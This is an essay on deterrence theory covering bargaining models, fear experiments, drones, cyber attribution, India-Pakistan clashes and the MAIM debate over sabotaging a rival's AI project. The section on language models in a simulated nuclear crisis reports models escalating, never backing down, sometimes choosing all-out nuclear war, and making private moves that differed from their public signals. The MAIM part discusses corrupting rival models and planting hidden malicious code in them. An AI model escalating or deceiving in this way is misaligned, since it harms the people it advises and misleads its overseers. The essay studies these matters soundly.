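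The cost of war and the first-mover advantage determine which situation applies. The first-mover advantage is how much a lone challenger improves its chance of winning if the other side fights. Suppose each side holds half the territory and values its own half at 75 and the other half at 25. In an open war, each side has an even chance of taking everything. The table shows what a side gains by challenging instead of doing nothing, before subtracting its private cost of challenging.

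| Cost of war to each side | First-mover advantage, in percentage points | Gain if the rival also challenges | Gain if the rival does nothing | Challenges are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | substitutes |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 25 | complements |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 22 | substitutes |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 25 | substitutes |

A large first-mover advantage increases the gain from challenging a passive rival, but it also increases the loss from staying passive when the rival challenges. The increase in the loss is larger here because losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Fear then drives both sides to challenge. When war is very destructive, avoiding a collision matters more, and a side that expects a challenge does better to hold back, which makes challenges substitutes. They would always be substitutes if governments cared more about gaining new land than about keeping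 their own.

In this model, a costlier war can make everyone less cautious. In the next table, the first-mover advantage stays at 10 points, and the private cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Cost of war to each side | Share of territory a lone challenger can claim | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 93% | 19% | 3.8% |
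| 40 | 100% | 22% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 100% | 19% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 14% | 2.0% |

As war becomes costlier, a side that faces a challenge gives up more to avoid war, so challenges become more rewarding. Once the cost reaches 40, a passive side gives up everything, so any further increase only makes a collision worse, and both sides become more careful. In Fearon's model, costlier war widens the bargaining range and so protects peace, but here the wider range gives each side more to gain by challenging.

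Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this explains why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said it was not, but that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier. The story fits the model well, but the model assumes that a challenger knows exactly how much its rival will concede. A challenger who might misjudge this would have reason to claim less or not to challenge at all.

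When only the defender's costs change, the effect depends on what the defender would have conceded. Suppose that war costs both sides 30 and the first-mover advantage is 10 points. If the defender's cost falls to 10, it will give up at most 80 per cent of the territory instead of 93. The rival's chance of challenging then falls from 19 to 14 per cent, as supporters of deterrence would expect. The defender's own chance barely changes, and the chance of war falls from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent.

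The same investment can backfire when moving first is a great advantage. Suppose that advantage is 40 points, and that the rival would lose 10 points in a war and the defender 50. If the defender's loss falls to 10, the defender would still give up everything to a lone challenger, so the rival has as much to gain from a challenge as before. But the defender now fears a collision much less, and its own chance of challenging rises from 18 to 29 per cent. In response, the rival's chance of challenging rises from 28 to 29 per cent. The chance of war rises from 5.0 to 8.7 per cent, mostly because the defender is bolder and very little because the rival is more afraid.

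Missile defence therefore looks better in this model than in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's. President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme aimed to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. Baliga and Sjöström argue that if the Cold War was a series of games of chicken, the programme would have discouraged Soviet challenges by making the United States look tougher and by making it less willing to concede. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find more danger because an attack in their model starts a war automatically, so a shield cannot work by preventing a concession. A shield can thus discourage a rival from seizing territory and still tempt its owner to launch a surprise attack.

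Both sides may also hold back if they expect to meet again. In an example with two rounds of bargaining, Baliga and Sjöström find that neither side challenges in the first round, although each would challenge 20 per cent of the time if there were only one round. A side that gains land in the first round faces a rival in the second that has less to lose and more to win back. Both sides hold back only if they care about the future and the land is fairly divided at the start. A strong country with very little territory may still challenge in the first round.

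### Fear in the laboratory

Historical cases rarely reveal whether a government attacked out of greed or fear. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game that separates the two. Two anonymous players each received 1,500 yen and could press a button on a screen within 60 seconds. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and the ability to strike back.

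Pressing the button could increase a player's own earnings only by preventing an attack, though a spiteful player might still press it to finish ahead of the other. In a second version, only one player could press the button, so that player had nothing to fear. In a later replication, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), almost half the players attacked in the ordinary version but only 1 out of 26 did when the opponent could not strike, so fear was the main reason for attacking.

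The fear was also justified, though the players themselves made it so by attacking. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, pressing gives a better expected result than waiting once the chance that the other player will press is above 18 per cent. Almost half the players pressed, so pressing was the better choice.

The replication used 176 students at Hokkaido University. It reduced the starting sum to 1,000 yen, about $9 at the time, and the victim's loss to 500 yen. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time 19.3 per cent of the players pressed the button, including 30 per cent of the men and about 5 per cent of the women. With the smaller loss, pressing earns more than waiting only if the chance that the other player will press is above 33 per cent. Those who pressed therefore earned about 40 yen less on average than they would have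 by waiting.

Both studies also divided players into groups by trivial preferences, such as whether they preferred Klee's paintings or Kandinsky's. Players were afraid enough of members of their own group to attack them about as often as they attacked outsiders. In the first study, 32 per cent attacked a member of the other group and 29 per cent a member of their own, a difference too small to be reliable. In the replication, the two rates were identical.

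The attack rate was lower when the victim had less to lose, as the theory of strategic risk would predict. But this compares separate experiments that also differed in other ways, including the length of the game. The theory does less well at predicting the level of aggression. It implies that peace should break down in both versions, because waiting stops being worthwhile while the chance of an attack is still well below one half. Yet more than half the players in the first study and four-fifths in the second stayed peaceful. The players knew all the sums of money, however, so the experiments do not reproduce the private estimates in the model.

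A longer game let players learn whether they could trust each other. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all accumulated earnings, had much poorer prospects and could no longer retaliate. The researchers used four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite and trust. They found that players did not act out of pure spite but strongly feared that the other player would. Mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably.

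Fear doesn't always lead to an attack. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, people in groups reported intense fear and hope when they faced a possible threat, but they did not change their behavior. Versions that added leaders or the power to punish gave different results.

In the button games and in Abbink and de Haan's game, the victim of a successful strike cannot retaliate. The games are therefore good tests of how people behave when a disarming strike always works, but they don't test whether cheaper retaliation deters one. They support the concern about survivability more directly, because taking away the opponent's ability to disarm a player eliminated nearly all of that player's aggression.

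In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang tested the related problem of the closing window. A rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player accepted it or fought. The rising player's chance of winning increased between the stages. The declining player fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could commit, and when the two could communicate or played repeatedly. High costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars under some conditions. This supports Fearon's view that costly war protects peace, but players could not seize territory in advance as they can in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

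### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported an experiment that used language models in place of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, competition for resources and fear of a first strike.

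On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

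Threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. Conflict sped up when both players had a record of doing what they had signalled. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and the most any of them did under pressure was reduce the level of violence.

The results differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Against the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. There were very few games, and those with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

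The finding about credibility seems to support the fear that a believable threat can provoke an attack. But Payne did not vary the cost of retaliation, so the experiment cannot show whether making it cheaper would have deterred or provoked attacks. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions less attractive than they are to a real government that can accept a draw.

The results are evidence about how these three models play this game, not about how states behave. A language model playing a president has no cities to lose or voters to answer to, and it has probably learned from many of the strategy books whose theories the experiment set out to test. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behaviour would matter most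 if a government relied on one for advice, since an adviser that never recommends backing down could make a crisis harder to end.

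## 2001 to 2026: drones, missiles and cyber attacks make retaliation cheaper

Since 2001, new weapons have let countries retaliate with less risk to their own forces. In 2002 President George W. Bush authorised the first known use of an armed drone to kill an al-Qaeda leader, in Yemen, according to *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022). American crews in Nevada later flew drones over Afghanistan without risk of being shot down.

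Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, divided the burden of using force into lives lost, money spent and political will needed, and found the burden lower with drones on all three measures. A Reaper, one of the main American armed drones, cost about $12 million. An F-22 fighter cost ten times as much, and keeping one member of the armed forces in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year. Long-range missiles also avoid putting pilots at risk, and a cyber attack need not put anyone near the target.

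### Does cheap force show weak resolve?

A government that can fight cheaply may find it harder to show resolve, if sinking costs is a way to show it. The political scientist Pfundstein Chamberlain used this idea in *Cheap Threats* to explain why weak states resist American threats of force even though the United States carries them out. *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), her post announcing the book, listed the ways the country had cut its costs: volunteer soldiers, private contractors, air power used from a distance, and wars paid for with borrowed money. The target of such a threat expects the United States to bomb for a while, then give up when continuing becomes expensive.

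Zegart drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2018 article, "Cheap Fights, Credible Threats". She argued that an expensive first move may show that a government is willing to start a fight, but not that it will keep going. The public is more likely to support a campaign that risks few of its own soldiers, so a threat to send drones "all day long" is believable. The article draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers studying in the United States at the National Defense University and the Naval War College. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that the survey ran from 2015 to 2017 and that Zegart took the results as a challenge to the belief in costly signals.

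The officers' experience makes them better stand-ins for decision-makers than students would be. But they were judging threats in a survey, and presumably few of them came from the states that the United States was trying to coerce. Zegart's claim also covers only a state with armed drones facing one without them. She was mainly interested in future drones that could survive in defended airspace, since air defences can easily shoot down a Reaper.

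Both writers discuss threats that cost little to carry out. Zegart argues that the low cost changes what a government will do, because the government can afford to continue. Pfundstein Chamberlain is concerned with what others can infer from the threat, since a government that cares little about the outcome can afford to make the same threat and carry out the first strikes. Her argument therefore also depends on threats costing little to issue.

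An example shows how both could be right. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a weaker state unless it gives up something worth 10. A determined government would continue until the damage reached 20, while a half-hearted one would stop at 3. The target thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government is determined.

Lower costs weaken the threat when they make a campaign cheap to start but leave it expensive to finish. If only the first strikes are cheap, both half-hearted and determined governments make the threat, so the target expects damage of 8.1 on average and resists. If the first strikes are expensive enough to put off a half-hearted government, only a determined one makes the threat, so the target expects damage of 20 and gives in. The target also gives in if drones make the whole campaign cheap, because even a half-hearted government will then continue until the damage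 reaches 20.

Pfundstein Chamberlain found that American threats between 1945 and 2007 succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, when using force had become cheaper. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that this comparison rests on 19 cases. If the true success rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

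Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. There is no evidence that a rumoured nuclear threat in 1953 reached Chinese officials. In 1970 Syrian tanks withdrew from Jordan because of breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, and the American fleet was there to deter the Soviet Union. In 1972 the United States had to bomb North Vietnam before it signed an agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, and the difference between the periods almost disappears.

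In Sechser's view, American force has been "not cheap enough". Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya thought the United States might, in Pfundstein Chamberlain's phrase, "drop a few bombs and go home", but doubted that it would accept the cost of a long ground war. President Obama confirmed this in 2011 by announcing that he would not send ground troops to Libya. Sechser's explanation fits the case studies better than the idea that cheap bombing hid America's resolve, because Gaddafi had judged that resolve correctly.

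The dispute applies only partly to retaliation, because Pfundstein Chamberlain studied compellence, the use of threats to make someone change what they are already doing. A government that wants to deter an attack doesn't need its rival to surrender or hand anything over. In the example, expected damage of 8.1 is too little to force the target to give up something worth 10, but would be enough to deter an attack on a prize worth 8.

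### When a small response replaces a large one

Cheaper retaliation can weaken deterrence even when everyone believes the defender will retaliate. In *When Capabilities Backfire* (2022), the political scientist Peter Schram studied a defender that can answer a challenge with war or with a lower level of conflict, which he calls hassling. If the defender gets better at hassling, it has less reason to go to war, so a challenger that once feared war can now expect a response it can tolerate.

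In the table's example, the attacker again wants a prize worth 4, and both sides get 0 if it does not attack. The new limited response, perhaps a drone strike, does the same damage as the old one, but the defender loses less by using it.

| Response to a challenge | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | -3.0 | 4 |
| Old limited response | -2.5 | 2 |
| War | -2.0 | -6 |
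| New limited response | -1.5 | 2 |

Before the improvement, the defender's best response to an attack is war, so the attacker does not attack. Afterwards, the defender's best response is the drone strike, so the attacker attacks and gains 2. The defender gets -1.5 instead of 0, even though its equipment is better and all its threats are believable.

This harm occurs only if the threat of war was already credible. If war would give the defender a payoff of -4, the defender would have faced the challenge anyway and chosen the old limited response, so the new weapon leaves it 1 unit better off. Schelling's proposal for a limited use of nuclear weapons over Berlin started from this kind of doubt about a larger threat. A stronger limited response also avoids the harm, because damage of more than 4 to the challenger would make the challenge unprofitable without a war.

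### Conventional forces under nuclear risk

Between two nuclear powers, even a limited response might lead to nuclear war by accident. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, asked whether this danger reduces the conventional forces that a defender needs. In his model, the defender first chooses its forces, which determine its chance of winning. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender fights or gives in. Neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose, but every day of fighting brings some chance of one.

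Deterrence works only if the defender is willing to fight and the challenger expects to lose by fighting. Let v be the territory's value to a side, and c that side's cost per unit of time at war, including the average cost of an accidental nuclear exchange. With suitable units, the defender will fight only if its chance of winning is at least 1 - v/c, using its own v and c. The challenger will hold back only if the defender's chance of winning is at least v/c, using the challenger's v and c. The defender's chance of winning must therefore meet the higher of these two thresholds.

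In the table, ordinary fighting costs each side 10 per unit of time, and nuclear risk adds 2.

| Value to defender and challenger | Nuclear risk | Needed for the defender to fight | Needed to put off the challenger | Needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | none | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 and 6 | some | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 and 3 | none | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 and 3 | some | 58% | 25% | 58% |

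When both sides care a lot about the territory, nuclear risk lets the defender rely on smaller forces, because the challenger has more to fear. When both care less, the main doubt is whether the defender will fight at all. Nuclear risk increases that doubt, so the defender needs larger forces to make fighting worthwhile. Schram suggests that the danger of nuclear war reduced the forces needed to defend West Germany. He also thinks that using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam might have required the United States to send even more troops to remain willing to fight.

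The same calculation shows when a lower execution cost is useful. If drones save the defender 2 units in the last row, the requirement falls back from 58 to 50 per cent, which cancels the effect of the nuclear risk. In the second row, the same saving changes nothing because the challenger already expects the defender to fight.

The risk of an accident also depends on how long a war lasts. Schram assumes that evenly matched sides fight longest. In his model, when the nuclear risk is small, an even fight lasts nearly three times as long as one that one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A government worried about accidents may therefore send a very large force to win quickly, or a small one that will soon lose.

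Schram's examples are the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956, with 30,000 troops, and India's decision in August 2019 to send at least 40,000 more soldiers and police to Kashmir as it ended the region's autonomy. Khrushchev later told his son that events in Hungary had moved so quickly that the Americans possibly had no time to intervene. Both governments also had local reasons to act fast, since each expected resistance from the people it was trying to control. Schram assumes in the model that a large, sudden attack is no more alarming than a small one, and leaves the alternative to later research. But a rival that sees its radars and air bases destroyed within an hour could easily think that a disarming strike has begun.

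### Retaliating against an unknown attacker

Governments can usually trace a missile to the country that launched it, but the victim of a cyber attack may not know who was responsible, or even that an attack took place. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender who can make three kinds of mistake.

A missed attack is one the defender never notices. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetence and sabotage by insiders. A defender can also blame the wrong culprit, as the United States did in 1998 when it attributed break-ins at military computers to Iraq. It sent a team to Abu Dhabi, who found only servers that the attackers had used as a relay. The culprits were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. A false alarm occurs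 when there was no attack. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but it was a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

In the model, one of several possible attackers may get a chance to attack. The defender sees evidence that may be misleading and decides whom to punish. It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one. If the benefit of retaliating is a quarter of the loss from a mistake, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

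An attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the extra risk of punishment. As with Myerson's rule, punishment that would have come anyway does not deter. If the defender becomes readier to retaliate, perhaps because mistakes now do less harm, every attacker attacks less often. Cheaper retaliation never provokes anyone in this model, because nobody can destroy the defender's weapons, innocent parties do not hit back, and the defender never starts a conflict on purpose.

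If one attacker attacks more often, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more often too. American officials believe that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was a natural suspect because of its earlier operations, including the hacking of Sony Pictures.

### When better detection backfires

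Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In one example, a bold attacker strikes at 80 per cent of its opportunities and a cautious one at 50 per cent. The defender must be more than 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates, and it misses a third of the attacks by each. It correctly attributes every attack it detects by the bold attacker, but the evidence also points to the bold attacker in half the attacks it detects by the cautious one.

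Evidence against the bold attacker is then right 76 per cent of the time, and evidence against the cautious attacker is always right, so the defender retaliates in both cases. Suppose that new sensors catch all of the bold attacker's attacks, but the newly detected ones look like the cautious attacker's work. Evidence against the cautious attacker is now right only 38 per cent of the time, so the defender stops acting on it. The cautious attacker then strikes at every opportunity.

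The cautious attacker is now behind more of the attacks that seem to come from the bold one. Evidence against the bold attacker is therefore right only 62 per cent of the time, and the defender stops acting on that too. It never retaliates, and both attackers strike whenever they can. If retaliating against the wrong attacker did less harm, so that the defender needed to be only 60 per cent sure, it would still punish the bold attacker, whose attack rate would return to 80 per cent, but the cautious one would still strike at every opportunity.

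Stronger proof can backfire even with only one possible attacker. Suppose an alarm follows 75 per cent of real attacks, but also sounds 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The defender needs to be at least 50 per cent sure of an attack before retaliating. The attacker strikes 25 per cent of the time, so exactly half of all alarms follow a real attack, and the defender retaliates after two alarms out of three.

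Investigators then find a way to prove guilt beyond doubt in a third of the alarms that follow real attacks. Alarms without proof are now less likely to be real, so the defender would ignore them if the rate of attack stayed the same. Proof is too rare to deter the attacker by itself, so the attacker strikes more often, until half of the alarms without proof are again real. This raises the rate of attack from 25 to 33 per cent. If the defender had instead halved its false alarms, the rate would have fallen to 14 per cent.

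In the model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, to catch attacks that the defender can attribute with certainty, or to improve detection without changing how well the defender identifies culprits. Missing an attack is better than detecting it with too little confidence to punish the culprit, because the vague evidence makes the defender less sure about everyone else.

In the model, a cheaper means of retaliation can weaken deterrence if it also does less damage. Suppose the defender is 55 per cent sure who attacked. A missile strike is worth 0.5 to it if the target is guilty and -0.5 if not, or 0.05 on average. A cyber attack is worth 0.3 or -0.2, or 0.075 on average, so the defender chooses it. If the cyber attack does a fifth of the damage of a missile strike, the attacker has much less to fear. Schram makes a similar argument about hassling, but here the defender chooses the weaker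 weapon because it fears punishing the wrong party. A new weapon that does more damage than the old ones never weakens deterrence in the model, though the model leaves out the danger that the victim will escalate.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate after some alarms but not all. In another example, half of the possible attackers always attack and the other half weigh the risk. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is strong or weak, and everyone attacks. If it can commit, its best rule is to retaliate 75 per cent of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. This deters the attackers who weigh the risk, which halves the number of attacks. With fewer attacks, weak evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, so the defender should ignore it.

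Baliga and colleagues use this result to question two proposals. The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on Russia and China, but threats are most effective against attackers who are easy to identify and close to being deterred, and these may not be the most aggressive ones. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake suggested in 2010 that governments should be held responsible for any cyber attack from their territory. That would give governments a reason to control their hackers, but weak evidence, such as the location of a server, would then be enough to justify retaliation.

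### India and Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025

India's position towards Pakistan resembles Clarke and Knake's rule. Militants have repeatedly attacked Indian targets, mostly in Kashmir, which both countries claim. India holds Pakistan responsible for sheltering and supporting them, but Pakistan denies involvement. Three times, India answered an attack with force across the border or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

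| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri | A suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama | Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam |
| India's response | Special forces raided sites just across the Line of Control | Aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory | Missiles, guided bombs and drones hit nine sites, some deep in Punjab province |
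| Pakistan's reply | Denied that a raid had taken place | Sent aircraft to bomb near Indian positions, shot down a jet and captured the pilot | Shot down Indian aircraft, then used drones and missiles |
| Furthest point | Firing along the Line of Control | One day of air combat and threats of missile strikes | Four days of fighting, with strikes on air bases by both sides |

Pakistan's denial of the 2016 Indian raid gave it a reason not to respond. It could not deny the 2019 air strike, although analysts studying satellite images doubted Indian claims of heavy damage. Pakistan captured an Indian pilot and returned him two days later. While he was a prisoner, according to Reuters, India threatened to fire at least six missiles and Pakistan promised a larger response. Using drones or missiles instead of piloted aircraft can avoid the risk of such a capture.

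In 2025 India relied much more on weapons it could launch from its own airspace. It struck on the night of 6 to 7 May and announced that it had hit only militant sites. Pakistan said it had shot down several of the aircraft involved, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. Both sides then sent many drones, and India attacked Pakistani air defences. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan near Rawalpindi, and Pakistan struck Indian bases. A ceasefire began that day.

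The fighting illustrates a danger of restrained retaliation. An Indian naval officer serving as a defence attaché said in June 2025 that India had lost aircraft because its political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistani military sites and air defences. The Indian embassy replied that the press had taken his remarks out of context. If his account is right, the obvious lesson for India is to destroy the air defences first next time. Pakistan can draw the same lesson, so it would have a reason to fire before India does in a new crisis.

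Nuclear weapons were also closer to the fighting than in the earlier exchanges. Nur Khan is near the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's arsenal. During the fighting, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied it. The announcement may have been only a signal. Even so, long-range missiles that can hit an air base precisely are easier to mistake for the start of a disarming strike than for a border raid.

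The 29 months between the Uri and Pulwama attacks, and the more than six years between Pulwama and Pahalgam, could be evidence that retaliation deters. But each exchange was more violent than the last, which could mean that it provokes. The three episodes are consistent with both claims, partly because India chose when to respond. It did not strike Pakistan after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, or after an attack on the Pathankot air base in January 2016. In November 2016, two months after India's raid, militants killed seven soldiers at Nagrota, and India announced no new raid. A list of Indian responses omits these cases, as well as any attack that militants planned and then abandoned out of fear.

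Other changes over the same period could have affected the number of attacks or the size of India's responses. India elected a more assertive government in 2014 and sent extra forces to Kashmir in August 2019, and the Indian and Pakistani armies renewed a ceasefire on the Line of Control in 2021. The militants' aims are also uncertain. A group that wants a war between India and Pakistan would welcome retaliation, and if Pakistan's army does not fully control such a group, punishing the army may not stop it.

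Schram's argument about hassling depends on what India would have done without its limited options. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India mobilised hundreds of thousands of troops for about ten months but did not invade. In 2008 it did not use force at all. This suggests Pakistan already had reason to doubt that India would start a large war, so air strikes probably added a punishment more than they replaced one. But militants or their supporters may now feel safer because they expect a few days of missiles instead of an invasion.

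After the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared that India had only paused its operation and would not distinguish between terrorists and governments that support them. The promise makes retaliation more likely, because he would lose face by ignoring another attack, but it also gives him less time to find out who was responsible. To learn whether such promises deter attacks, historians would need records of what Pakistani officers and militant leaders expected India to do, like those that revealed Stalin's reasoning about Korea.

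## 2025 and 2026: threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

India used force against Pakistan after attacks had killed people. Some writers on AI want governments to threaten force much earlier, while a rival is still building AI that might make it too powerful to resist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems.

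Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might quickly invent weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and think a government that foresees this will hold back. They offer this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as both a forecast and a policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a regime of this kind as a possible default, but with considerable uncertainty about how it would work and how stable it would be.

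The main trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The threatened response starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. It then escalates to open cyber attacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Starting with milder attacks gives the target a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether they are enough.

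### Who strikes first?

Each side could call itself the defender. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a threat of sabotage is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that this objection "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. But sabotage would be the first use of force, against a project that had not yet harmed anyone, so the country that owns the project would see it as a first strike.

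Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, not retaliation, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In Fearon's terms, the motive is mostly preventive, since waiting would leave the saboteur weaker.

In this section, the leader is the country with the most advanced AI project, and the rival is the country threatening to sabotage it. The threat is more believable when the rival would lose less by carrying it out. If the leader would lose little by retaliating, the rival has more reason to leave the project alone. Most of this literature treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, although Russia may have more reason to use sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

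### Can the rival see the project coming?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most systematic case against the proposal. Abecassis doubts that anyone could tell from outside when to use force. MIRI's objection is not to force itself, since its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that governments should ban frontier AI development by treaty and be willing to bomb data centres that broke the ban.

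AI research becomes automated gradually, so a leader could use salami tactics, advancing a little at a time. A model built to write ordinary software is also likely to be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign spy would know even less. A model's abilities can also keep growing after training. Once AI systems were plainly doing all the research, a rival might have too little time left to respond.

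Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs to see inside a project to know when to carry out the threat, but can't get that access without the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that lax security at most AI companies lets foreign governments watch them. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. The United States has not specified exactly which cyber attacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly points out that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its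 aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it were sure that none would.

These examples help less with detection. A blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace is easy to notice, but a gradual increase in the share of research done by machines has no obvious moment of attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the early stages of this process are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. If so, American and Chinese developers are already partway towards the line, and neither government can easily tell how far.

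MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Both are easier to see from outside, but banning them would also cover many useful projects that threaten nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that better inspection could support an earlier line if recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as the line.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

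Sabotage that prevents a project from succeeding deters by denial, because the opponent expects to fail, rather than by punishment, which makes him expect to suffer even if he succeeds. MIRI considers denial more stable but doubts that sabotage can provide it. Engineers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings under different operators, who could cut the power before an attack spread.

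Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the American and Chinese governments. Players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyber attacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in these games, though he admits the sample is limited. The outcomes depend on the rules the designers wrote for sabotage, so the games are better evidence about what players try than about what would work.

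Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay can be enough. A leader under threat would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. A rival could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If the leader continued anyway, other governments would at least know its intentions.

The effect of a delay depends on how often the rival can repeat it. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and each attack destroys one month's progress. The project takes 22 months if the rival attacks every two months, and never finishes if the rival attacks every month. Cheaper sabotage could therefore prevent a project from finishing rather than just delay it, unless the leader's engineers learned to stop the attacks.

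Delaney suggests another way to make sabotage last. China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with the military work that was supposed to give it a decisive advantage. False claims would take almost no effort, but American engineers would presumably learn to discount them if they kept finding nothing.

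### Would the leader back down?

Delaney divides the forecast into three claims and assigns each a probability, assuming that those above it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

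Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. They are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. Raising each by 10 percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 gives 15 per cent.

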